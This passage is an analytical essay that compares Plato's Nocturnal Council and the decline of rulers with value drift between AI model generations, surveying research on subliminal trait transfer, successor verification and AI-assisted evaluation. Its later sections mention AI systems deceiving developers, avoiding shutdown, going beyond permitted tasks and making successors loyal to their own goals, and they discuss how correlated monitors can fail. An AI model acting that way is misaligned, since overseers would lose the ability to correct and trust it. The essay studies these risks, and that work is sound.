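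Soon afterwards the Athenian limits their freedom to revise. Officials may change the rules for festivals during a ten-year trial, but after that the rules are fixed, and any change needs the agreement of all the officials, all the people and all the oracles (772a–d). This limit does not fit the example of the picture very well, since a picture keeps fading after ten years.

### The Nocturnal Council

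Near the end of Book XII, the Athenian says that founders have not finished their work until they find a way to preserve it for ever (960b–e). He recalls the three Fates, the last of whom, Atropos, makes a person's destiny irreversible. Magnesia's laws are not yet irreversible, and he proposes to make them so through a body that scholars call the Nocturnal Council. It meets every day between dawn and sunrise, when its members are free from other business.

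Plato lists the members twice, with some differences.

| Account | Senior members | Younger members |
|---|---|---|
| 951d–952b | Priests who have won the award of merit; the ten oldest Law-wardens; the official in charge of education and his predecessors | One for each senior member, aged thirty to forty |
| 961a–b | The ten oldest Law-wardens; everyone who has won the award of merit; travellers who have passed a test on their return | One for each senior member, aged at least thirty |

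The priests are apparently the auditors, who serve Apollo and the sun god Helios. On the first account, the council would begin with 23 senior members and 23 younger ones if nobody filled two places.

A senior member chooses a young man he thinks suitable by nature and training, and the others must approve him. If they refuse, they keep the nomination secret, especially from the young man. If he joins and proves unworthy, they blame the man who invited him. The other citizens watch the young men who are admitted closely, honour them when they do well, and disgrace them more than other men if they turn out badly.

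The Athenian compares the city to a head (964e–965a). The young members are its eyes, because they are quick and look out over the whole city. They report what they see to the old members, who correspond to reason and rely on the young men's help in deciding what to do. The young also learn whatever the old approve, so the council trains possible successors while it works.

The Nocturnal Council's main subject is the purpose of the laws. A doctor can name health as his aim and a general can name victory, but most cities cannot say what they aim at, so their laws point in different directions (962d–e). Some want a particular class to rule, and others want wealth, freedom, or power over their neighbours. Magnesia aims at virtue, which has four forms: courage, moderation, justice and wisdom. The council's members must be able to explain how these differ and why all four are called virtue (963c–964a).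 The differences are easy to explain. For example, animals and small children can be brave without reasoning, but nobody can be wise without it. Neither Clinias nor Megillus can explain why all four are called virtue, and the Athenian does not supply the answer. Members must also study astronomy and the proofs that the gods exist.

Travellers bring the council information from abroad (951a–952d). Magnesia forbids private travel and lets nobody leave before forty. But a respected man over fifty may spend up to ten years observing other cities, and he should seek out the few inspired people, who appear in badly governed cities as often as in good ones. He reports to the council on anything that might confirm or correct the city's laws. The Athenian thinks a city cannot keep its laws safe if its people follow them from habit alone, without conviction, and that it will not stay perfect without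 such journeys. If the traveller comes back corrupted, he must live privately and speak to nobody about his supposed wisdom. A court can put him to death if he goes on interfering in education and the laws.

### Whether the philosophers return

The council has limited duties in most of these passages, but the last pages suggest a much larger role. The Athenian says that nobody can make laws for the council until it exists, and that its members must then decide their own powers (968c). If it comes into being, he says, "we must hand over to it the State" (969b). Aristotle thought the *Laws* gradually returns to the constitution of the *Republic*, and some modern scholars have seen the council's members as philosopher-kings under another name.

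Glenn Morrow rejected this view in *Plato's Cretan City* (1960), a study of the *Laws*. According to Klosko, Morrow argues that the council's only formal duties are to question returning travellers and deal with imprisoned atheists. It needs no others because its members already hold the highest offices, where they can use what they learn on the council. Morrow compares it to an expert commission that advises a modern legislature. The council would also identify promising young men for later office. In a reply to Klosko, *Knowledge and Law in Plato's Statesman and Laws*, Marquez (2011) reports that scholars since Morrow have generally found the council consistent with the rest of the dialogue.

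Klosko objects that Plato discusses revising the laws in at least six places, and each time gives the work to the Law-wardens without mentioning the council. One of these passages (*Laws* 957a–b) comes only a few pages after the council first appears as a body concerned with the laws. In it, the Law-wardens complete the rules for court procedure and then seal them as unchangeable. Christopher Bobonich replies that only special subjects such as children's games have fixed rules. Klosko answers that the fixed rules include procedure in farming disputes, which the Athenian considers too minor for an old lawgiver's attention. If even these rules cannot change, the important laws presumably cannot either.

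A defender of Morrow could say that the Law-wardens revise the laws for the first ten years and the council after that. Klosko finds this plausible but sees no direct evidence for it. It would also be odd to make the Law-wardens' work permanent just before better-educated people took over. He concludes that Plato changed his plan while writing and did not rework the earlier books. The *Laws* was probably unfinished when Plato died, and according to ancient reports his student Philip of Opus completed it.

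Klosko's evidence is strong, but the conflict begins before the council. The laws, like the painter's picture, need continual repair, yet the rules for festivals become fixed only a few pages later. Plato seems to have wanted laws that could improve and laws that nobody could tamper with, and he had trouble combining the two well before Book XII. Klosko still thinks the philosopher-king reading of the council is the most plausible, but he no longer believes that anyone can prove it.

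Verlinsky (2016), in *The Nocturnal Council in Plato's Laws*, challenges a different part of Morrow's account. He finds no evidence that the council studies or teaches, and assigns that work to a separate school, which the Athenian proposes at 968c–e. His reading is hard to reconcile with the rule that younger members must learn what their elders approve (952a), but it fits the later passage, where future members need long instruction before the council can exist.

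The strongest argument against handing the city to the council comes from the Athenian, who has said that no mortal can hold power without answering to anyone. A council that set its own powers and controlled the city would have that kind of power. Its members could still face audits and prosecution as individual officials, but the auditors apparently sit on the council too.

### How far the difficulty remains

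Choosing members for the council raises some of the same problems as choosing guardians. The old members select the young ones, so a foolish generation may invite the wrong people and overlook the right ones. In Kallipolis, the wrong people would go on to rule, but in Magnesia a young member has to win an election to hold high office later. The citizens can also elect someone the council never invited. The council's bad choices therefore do not automatically determine the next generation of rulers.

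The voters are not fully independent, however. They judge candidates by standards they learned as children, and the official in charge of education comes from the Law-wardens and sits on the council. If he does his work badly for long enough, the voters will choose worse officials, who will elect worse heads of education after him. The harm would spread more slowly than in Kallipolis, and a good successor could interrupt it, since each head of education serves only five years. Magnesia also has no common breeding programme that could go wrong.

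Written law, like a property qualification, can be applied by someone who is not wise. An auditor of average intelligence can compare an official's conduct with the text and see that he took a bribe. Travellers' reports from abroad could help reveal mistakes that everyone at home shares, which the rulers of Kallipolis had no obvious way to notice. But the council decides whether a traveller has come back wiser or corrupted, so unwise members might reject the information they most need.

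None of this provides a test for the knowledge the council is supposed to have. The Athenian says it would be pointless to write down when and for how long members should study each subject, because learners cannot tell whether they are studying it at the right time until they have understood some of it (968d–e). The first members would therefore need a teacher who already understood it. Megillus concludes that he and Clinias must persuade the Athenian to stay or else give up founding the city (969c–d). *Outside the Law Code*, a chapter on the council, asks whether the Athenian is a philosopher-king after all and, if not, what qualifies him to make laws. If he is, Magnesia depends on a philosopher-king at its founding, even though it was designed not to need one.

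The Athenian admits that they are staking the whole constitution on a throw of the dice, which may come up three sixes or three ones (968e–969a). How much they could lose depends on the powers that the council gives itself. A foolish council that only advised would leave the elections, courts and audits in place, but the laws would slowly become outdated because nobody understood them well enough to repair them. A foolish council that controlled the city could also rewrite the laws.

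## Value drift from one AI system to the next

Magnesia and Kallipolis both rely on one generation to produce the next. Companies that make AI systems have a similar problem, because they regularly replace their models and often use an older one to help make a newer one. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which its makers adjust during training. The companies want each new model to be more capable than the last without having worse aims. Value drift is a change in aims from one model to the next that the companies did not choose and would not approve.

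No published author seems to have drawn the comparison below from Book VIII, so its strength depends on how well the details fit. An essay called *Plato Meets Artificial Intelligence* compares the philosopher-kings to the dream of an all-knowing, all-wise machine, but it describes these rulers as celibate and so leaves out the breeding programme, where the city's decline begins. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle, not Plato, to AI systems that might one day govern people.

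### Matching the four steps

| Step in Kallipolis | Nearest step in making a language model |
|---|---|
| Breeding | Choosing the training data and any older model that the new one copies or learns from |
| Education | Further training, which shapes how the model answers people |
| Testing | Evaluation of its abilities and behaviour |
| Appointment | Release to the public |

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimisation, it learns to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated more highly.

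Breeding is the hardest step to match in AI training. A guardian's child has a certain nature before anyone tells him a story, whereas a language model gets its abilities and habits from the same text. Pretraining therefore resembles the guardians' early education in music as much as their birth. The comparison works better for the older generation's influence. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models now write training text for other models, filter it, and judge other models' answers.

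Researchers use "drift" to mean several different things. A model's opinions can change during training, one model can pass a trait to another, and a company's new release can behave differently from its last. Evidence that one of these happens does not necessarily show that the others do.

### Changes during one model's training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training to see when the opinions they expressed changed. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration. They started with four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, saved copies at regular intervals, and had each copy answer every question five times. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with its classifications 92% of the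 time.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It was near its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only one point, while that of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15.

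The two collections contain different opinions, which probably explains the result. Among the relevant examples sampled, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model that often avoided taking sides, and the new model seems to have learned to do the same. The people who assembled these collections mainly wanted to help models follow instructions. They did not choose the change in opinions, though they might not have objected to it.

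Preference optimisation usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets differ more in style than in opinion. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained other models to prefer one side. With one popular method, support for immigration rose by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred, but the model moved only part of the way towards opposing answers when those were preferred. A second method, which penalises departures from the starting model, changed almost nothing.

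So early training was hard to undo, like the dye in Socrates' carefully prepared wool. But the claim that preference optimisation with ordinary data causes "minimal to no value drift" goes slightly too far. In the paper's own results, two of the three methods raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca raised support for immigration.

### Traits hidden in numbers

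In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
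3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats much more than it did before this training, even when every mention of cats is filtered out. Plato had a similar worry about music, where a new style gets past the overseers because it seems to be only play.

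Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind this. If the two models start with identical weights, under suitable conditions training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. The same weights produce both the number lists and the answers about animals, so learning to imitate the lists can change the answers.

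This condition would matter a great deal for succession, because a developer who built a new model on the same base as its teacher might pass on traits that nobody had noticed. Starting from a different base would avoid most of the danger.

Tang and colleagues tested whether teacher and student must share a base model, using families of small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on number lists from a model without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of the students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared base model is therefore not necessary,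 but it makes transfer through numbers much stronger.

Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. With this method, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. This could matter more in practice because, they say, developers increasingly use such methods in post-training. However, their detailed experiments mostly used models with only 160 million weights, and almost all the traits were preferences for animals.

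Other attempts to pass preferences between unrelated models have had mixed results. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer through numbers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, a Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports some transfer between model families, but it was weaker and less stable than transfer within one model.

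Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training allow transfer. Many use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The size of this set depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it a fragile artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. With this change, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on the same 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible LoRA named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

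Feng and colleagues make the stronger case because they also found that training all the weights can transfer the preference if the student sees far more examples. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights. Small LoRAs and large datasets are both common choices, so a developer could strengthen the effect unintentionally.

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a set of values. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the usual procedure of instructing the teacher worked clearly in only one of the four models they tried. It failed when the trait was a more complicated opinion, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans. They developed a stronger method, but it changes the teacher's internal workings directly, so it is less like what would happen by accident.

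### Learning from text about AI

A model can also pick up behaviour from what people and other models have written about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one in line with its makers' intentions and one "misaligned", such as deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

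| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios from articles | Misaligned choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The additional documents made up only about 1% of the training data. The researchers had other models write nearly 15 million of them, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction, based on the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks. The improvement from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios therefore suggests that the model had learned something general. The documents about bad behaviour, however, did not change the results on those scenarios.

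Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about good behaviour still made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on more text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to such text may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

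This result is evidence against the simple view that bad examples produce bad successors. It also suggests a different policy from Plato's, whose overseers protect the young mainly by keeping out new styles of music. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing discussion. But the models were only choosing between two written options, and they might behave differently when carrying out a real task.

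### Changes between one release and the next

Most users see only the finished product, so for them the clearest sign of drift would be a new release that behaves worse than the old one. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four pairs of releases, using 726 prompts that 26 specialists wrote to get a model to help with crime, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

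| Older release | Newer release | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Two families became easier to misuse and two became harder, so there was no general decline. The GPT figure also combines two opposite changes. Attacks that included an image succeeded 18 points more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, while text-only attacks succeeded 4 points less often. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different rates for some of the older models, so the sizes of the changes are less certain than they appear in the table.

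Even if the figures are right, they do not show that any model's values changed. The newer GPT and Claude models refused to answer much less often, and a refusal counts as harmless. Their makers may have wanted fewer refusals because earlier models refused too many reasonable requests, and some extra harmful answers could result from that choice. The researchers could not determine this because they had no access to the companies' training methods. The raters also changed, from 17 people for the older models to 12 for the newer ones.

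### Whether small changes add up

Plato's city declines over several generations, each starting from the faults of the last. None of these experiments covers that many generations of models. Bhatia and colleagues studied changes within single models, Ford and colleagues compared two releases in each family, and the work on subliminal learning mostly involves one teacher and one student.

Research in 2024 on "model collapse" did look at longer lines of models. Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before, and the models gradually lost the rarer kinds of text, then got worse in general. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse could be avoided by adding the machine-written text to the original human data instead of replacing it. This research examined the quality and variety of the models' writing, not their values. But it suggests that AI systems have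 an advantage over Polybius's heirs, who lacked their grandparents' experience, because a new model can learn from the same data as its distant predecessors.

The danger would depend on whether the changes from one model to the next add up, cancel out or get corrected. Suppose each new model differs from the last by one unit on some scale of values. If every change goes in the same direction, the line will be 100 units from where it began after 100 changes. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the changes partly cancel out, and the typical distance is about 10 units. If training also removes half the accumulated distance each time, the typical distance never rises much above one unit.

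The worrying case is therefore a steady push in one direction that the tests do not detect. This could happen if models scored well for seeming well behaved and developers kept choosing the model with the best score. Developers could respond by changing the tests or by training each model towards a fixed written standard, much as Magnesia's officials judge conduct against its laws. A written standard helps only if it is right and the tests measure whether models meet it. The mixed results from the eight releases are slight evidence against a common direction, but two generations are too few to conclude much.

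### Copies and old versions

The comparison with Plato fails most clearly because rulers die. Nobody can make an exact copy of a wise ruler before he grows old, but a model's weights are numbers in a file, which a developer can copy exactly and store indefinitely. Ramón Cámara describes the ideal city's decline as irremediable, whereas a developer who finds that a new model has gone wrong can often restore the old one.

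Researchers already rely on this. Tang and colleagues reloaded versions of a model saved at 13 points in its pretraining and used each as a teacher for every version, including itself. An early version could therefore learn from a later one, as if a guardian of seventy could teach himself at twenty. Old and new versions can also take the same tests, whereas the examiners of Kallipolis can only compare today's candidates with what they remember of rulers who have died.

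Developers can restore a previous model, which removes one of the assumptions behind the argument that wise rule cannot last. In the earlier invented example, a 1% risk of permanent failure at each succession cut the chance of survival to about one half after 69 successions. If developers notice nine failures out of ten and restore the previous model each time, the risk drops to 0.1%, and the chance of survival falls to one half only after about 693 successions.

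Kallipolis had to replace its older rulers as they died, but AI developers can keep an old model in service while they try again if its successor fails their tests. They may not want to, because the old model will be less capable and will lack information about recent events, and a competitor may release a better one. Still, developers can choose to resist these pressures, whereas Plato's city falls under a law that everything must decay.

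An exact copy of a model can behave differently in a new setting. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction identifying the student as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. With that instruction, the best-performing version mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without it, the same model, with unchanged weights, did so in 13%. A developer who restored an old model but changed its instructions might not get the old behaviour back.

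Copying a model preserves its faults along with its good traits. Restoring an earlier version therefore works only if someone saved one from before the fault appeared and can identify it. A hidden trait in a base model could be present in every saved copy and in every model built from it. Restoring an old model also doesn't remove the text its replacement wrote, which may already be on the web or in another developer's training data, where later models can learn from it.

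## AI systems that help build and judge their successors

Restoring an old model helps only if someone notices that the new one is worse. Developers still make that judgement, but they increasingly use AI systems to write code for new models, run experiments and grade the results. An AI system, or the people who rely on it, may then have to judge whether a more capable successor shares its aims.

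An AI system that builds a successor more intelligent than itself has to make sure the successor is trustworthy. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the hardest form of a wider problem. The problem also arises when a person wants to build an AI system that will reliably help with that person's goals, or when an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve goals, wants to be sure that its future self will keep pursuing them. The system building the successor may not fully understand its own goals, so it may not know what to look for.

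The difficulty of judging a more capable successor is less severe in Kallipolis. Plato hopes that each generation will be better than the last, but the elders have completed the same education as the candidates and can follow their reasoning. An AI system cannot expect to predict every decision of a more capable successor, because if it could, there would be little need for the successor.

### The limits of proof

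Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest such agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action will achieve its goal. It might consider whether to switch on a successor with the same goal, axioms and rule about proof.

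1. The successor will act only when it has proved that its action achieves the goal.
2. The agent cannot check all these proofs in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen.
3. The agent therefore needs to prove a general principle, that whatever its axioms prove is true.
4. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this principle.

The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. Take S to be "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it worthless. Similarly, an agent that could prove this conditional for every statement S could prove that any action, however disastrous, achieves its goal.

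So the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if nothing is wrong with either. Plato, by contrast, assumes that wise examiners can at least recognise when a candidate is as wise as they are.

The agent could get around this by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Suppose system 100 can prove that system 99 is reliable, system 99 can prove the same of system 98, and so on down to system 0. An agent that uses system 100 can then approve a successor that uses system 99. But after a hundred successions, the agent uses system 0, which cannot prove that any successor is reliable. Even if the agents' goals never change, each generation can prove less than the one before, and the first agent's system limits how many successions are possible.

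*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead limits what the successor may do. If the successor can think but not act, the first agent only has to judge its particular conclusions, not approve in advance every judgement it might make. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. The drawback is that the first agent has to stay in charge.

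Other proposals change what the agent has to prove or the logic it uses. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests proving that proofs of safety will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

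Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents can avoid the theorem altogether if they accept probabilities instead of certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on his observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

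In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a plan that specifies an action for every situation. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, it never gains by modifying itself, because it could have put the same behaviour into the plan. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since no realistic agent can plan for everything at once. An agent with such a plan also never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot predict.

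In the other version, the agent decides what to do in each situation separately, but it may then fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again and miss the larger prize. An agent with this weakness has a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption. It also assumes that each modification changes only one decision, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect even improved results to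 remain "woefully unrealistic".

The definition of trust is also limited because a perfect tiling theorem would protect bad values as well as good ones, since an agent with terrible goals would usually want its successors to keep them. Demski and colleagues recognise this and suggest that trust between humans and AI may be the more important case, because it concerns which properties are worth preserving.

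None of this describes today's language models, which do not choose their answers by proving theorems. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but other evidence might still justify confidence in a successor, just as people often have good reason to trust their colleagues without proof.

### How much of the work AI systems now do

In practice, developers rely on tests and human review. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes this work in unusual detail. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic reviewed past failures of claude.ai and found that such a check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

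Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals and deciding which results to trust, and cannot yet design its own successor. But if progress continues, the company expects that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the results.

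In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of an experiment that bears directly on succession. A group of Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. Anthropic measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the fully trained strong model 80, the human researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents just over 79.

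The result is striking, but the comparison is uneven. Two people working forty hours each would have had about a tenth of the agents' time. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. Most importantly, the researchers could check the strong model against correct answers. Nobody will have such answers when a model outperforms every available judge, or when the question is what its goals really are.

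### Whether the testers can still test

The rulers in Book VIII lose the ability to test their successors because their own education gets worse. AI testers could lose that ability without getting worse, if the models become too capable for the tests to assess.

This has begun to happen with measurements of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In June 2026 METR said that its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. These tests do not measure a model's aims, but they help people judge how much harm it could do if its aims were bad, so losing them makes a mistake about aims more dangerous.

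Some tests can still work when the system being tested is far more capable than the examiner. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The examiner needs only a clock and the fixed checks to judge the result, much as an official in an oligarchy needs only a record of a candidate's property to judge whether he qualifies for office.

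Research judgement is harder to test this way. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Claude generally has better judgement than researchers. A Claude judge might also favour ideas like its own, especially if models from one family share hidden traits, so scores could rise because the tested models had become more like the judge.

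Even an accurate score can favour the wrong candidate. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods keep developing the agents that score highest on programming tests, but the team found that these scores do not match an agent's potential for self-improvement. For example, an agent that scores 60 might have descendants that stop at 62, while one that scores 55 might have descendants that reach 75. Plato's rulers also have to educate and choose the next generation, and a candidate could pass every trial of courage and loyalty but be bad at that.

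Human reviewers could catch some of what these tests miss, but they have limited time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint on the company's work. If Claude produces code faster than people can read it, the company must either slow down, read less carefully, or have Claude do more of the reviewing.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why adding more checks might not solve this. A legislature can hand decisions to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge its results and take the power back. These safeguards are partly independent when the difference in ability between the two parties is moderate, but Rost argues that they weaken together when it is very large, because they all require people to understand what the more capable party is doing.

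If three independent checks each miss one bad model in ten, together they miss only one in a thousand. But if all three fail in the same cases, they still miss one in ten, and a developer who assumes they are independent will think the system is a hundred times safer than it is. Rost is discussing a future superintelligence with authority over people, but a developer can make the same mistake much sooner if one family of models writes the code, reviews it and marks the tests.

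### Whether the best candidate must be appointed

Plato's elders put the best of an unworthy generation into office, but an AI developer can refuse to release an unworthy successor. For example, a company might cancel a planned release because the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do in internal tests.

In this case the tests still work well enough to catch a serious fault, and the company can fall back on its previous model. This is similar to leaving posts empty, which let the invented city in the recovery model survive a bad generation.

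But public release is only one kind of appointment. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and this matters more for succession. To keep the model's faults out of its successors, a refusal to appoint it would have to cover this work too.

Refusing is also harder for a company with competitors. The elders of Kallipolis had no rival guardians waiting to take over if they left posts empty. Suppose five companies each have a similar unsafe model and a 90% chance of refusing to release it. If they decide independently, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one releases its model, even though every company is fairly careful. A company that expects this may also think its own refusal would achieve little, and so be less likely to refuse.

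Anthropic similarly says that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in the lead. It would like the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American quotes it, so that alignment research (on making AI systems pursue the intended goals) can keep up. To make this possible, it proposes a system for companies in several countries to verify that the others had stopped too.

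This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but it has some merit. If the most careful developer drops out, a less careful one may build the model that everyone else copies. Still, competition only makes refusal harder, not impossible. A company can probably hold back one model for a few months more easily than it can stop for years, so a fault that takes years to fix would be a better test of its willingness to refuse.

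### Handing authority to AI systems

Some people want AI systems to do more than help choose other AI systems. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people should eventually hand power to AI systems, provided the systems are intelligent, reflective and virtuous. Such systems might discover moral truths or, if there are none, work out a compromise between people's values. This is close to Plato's case for philosopher-kings, because both would give power to whoever best understands what is good.

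The author stresses that people should hand over power only if they have guarantees. One reader replied that it would be hard to solve alignment and to verify that the solution would hold "robustly, forever". Another asked what would happen if reflective AI systems concluded that human values were wrong. An AI that kept to those values would be acting on a mistake, but one that abandoned them would no longer be aligned with the people who had trusted it. Guaranteeing that an AI will reason well is therefore different from guaranteeing that it will keep its makers' values, and supporters of a handover need to say which guarantee they want.

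A third reader worried that someone could seize control of a ruling AI. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI system in ways they cannot rewrite a person, so whoever controlled a ruling AI would control every institution at once. The author answered that AI systems controlled by a corporation or state presumably would not be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make virtuous systems, wait until the public had handed over power, and then take control of them. The reader seems right, because someone could still tamper with a system that was virtuous at the handover.

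Inoue classifies a single ruling AI as a philosopher-king if its alignment succeeds and as a tyranny if it fails. People might be unable to tell which they had, because either could make itself look good. They might still judge it by its results, just as Plato's critics can say that people can judge human rulers by theirs. Rost doubts that this would work if the gap in ability between the AI and people were large enough, because people would not know whether a disappointing result was a failure or the best anyone could have done.

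Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit for an objection that does not depend on verification. For Pettit, a person is unfree whenever someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in his life, even if that someone is kind and never uses it. A perfectly good AI ruler would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. This objection has no force for someone who cares only about the quality of decisions, and Plato would probably have rejected it, but it explains why many people would object to a handover even with perfect guarantees.

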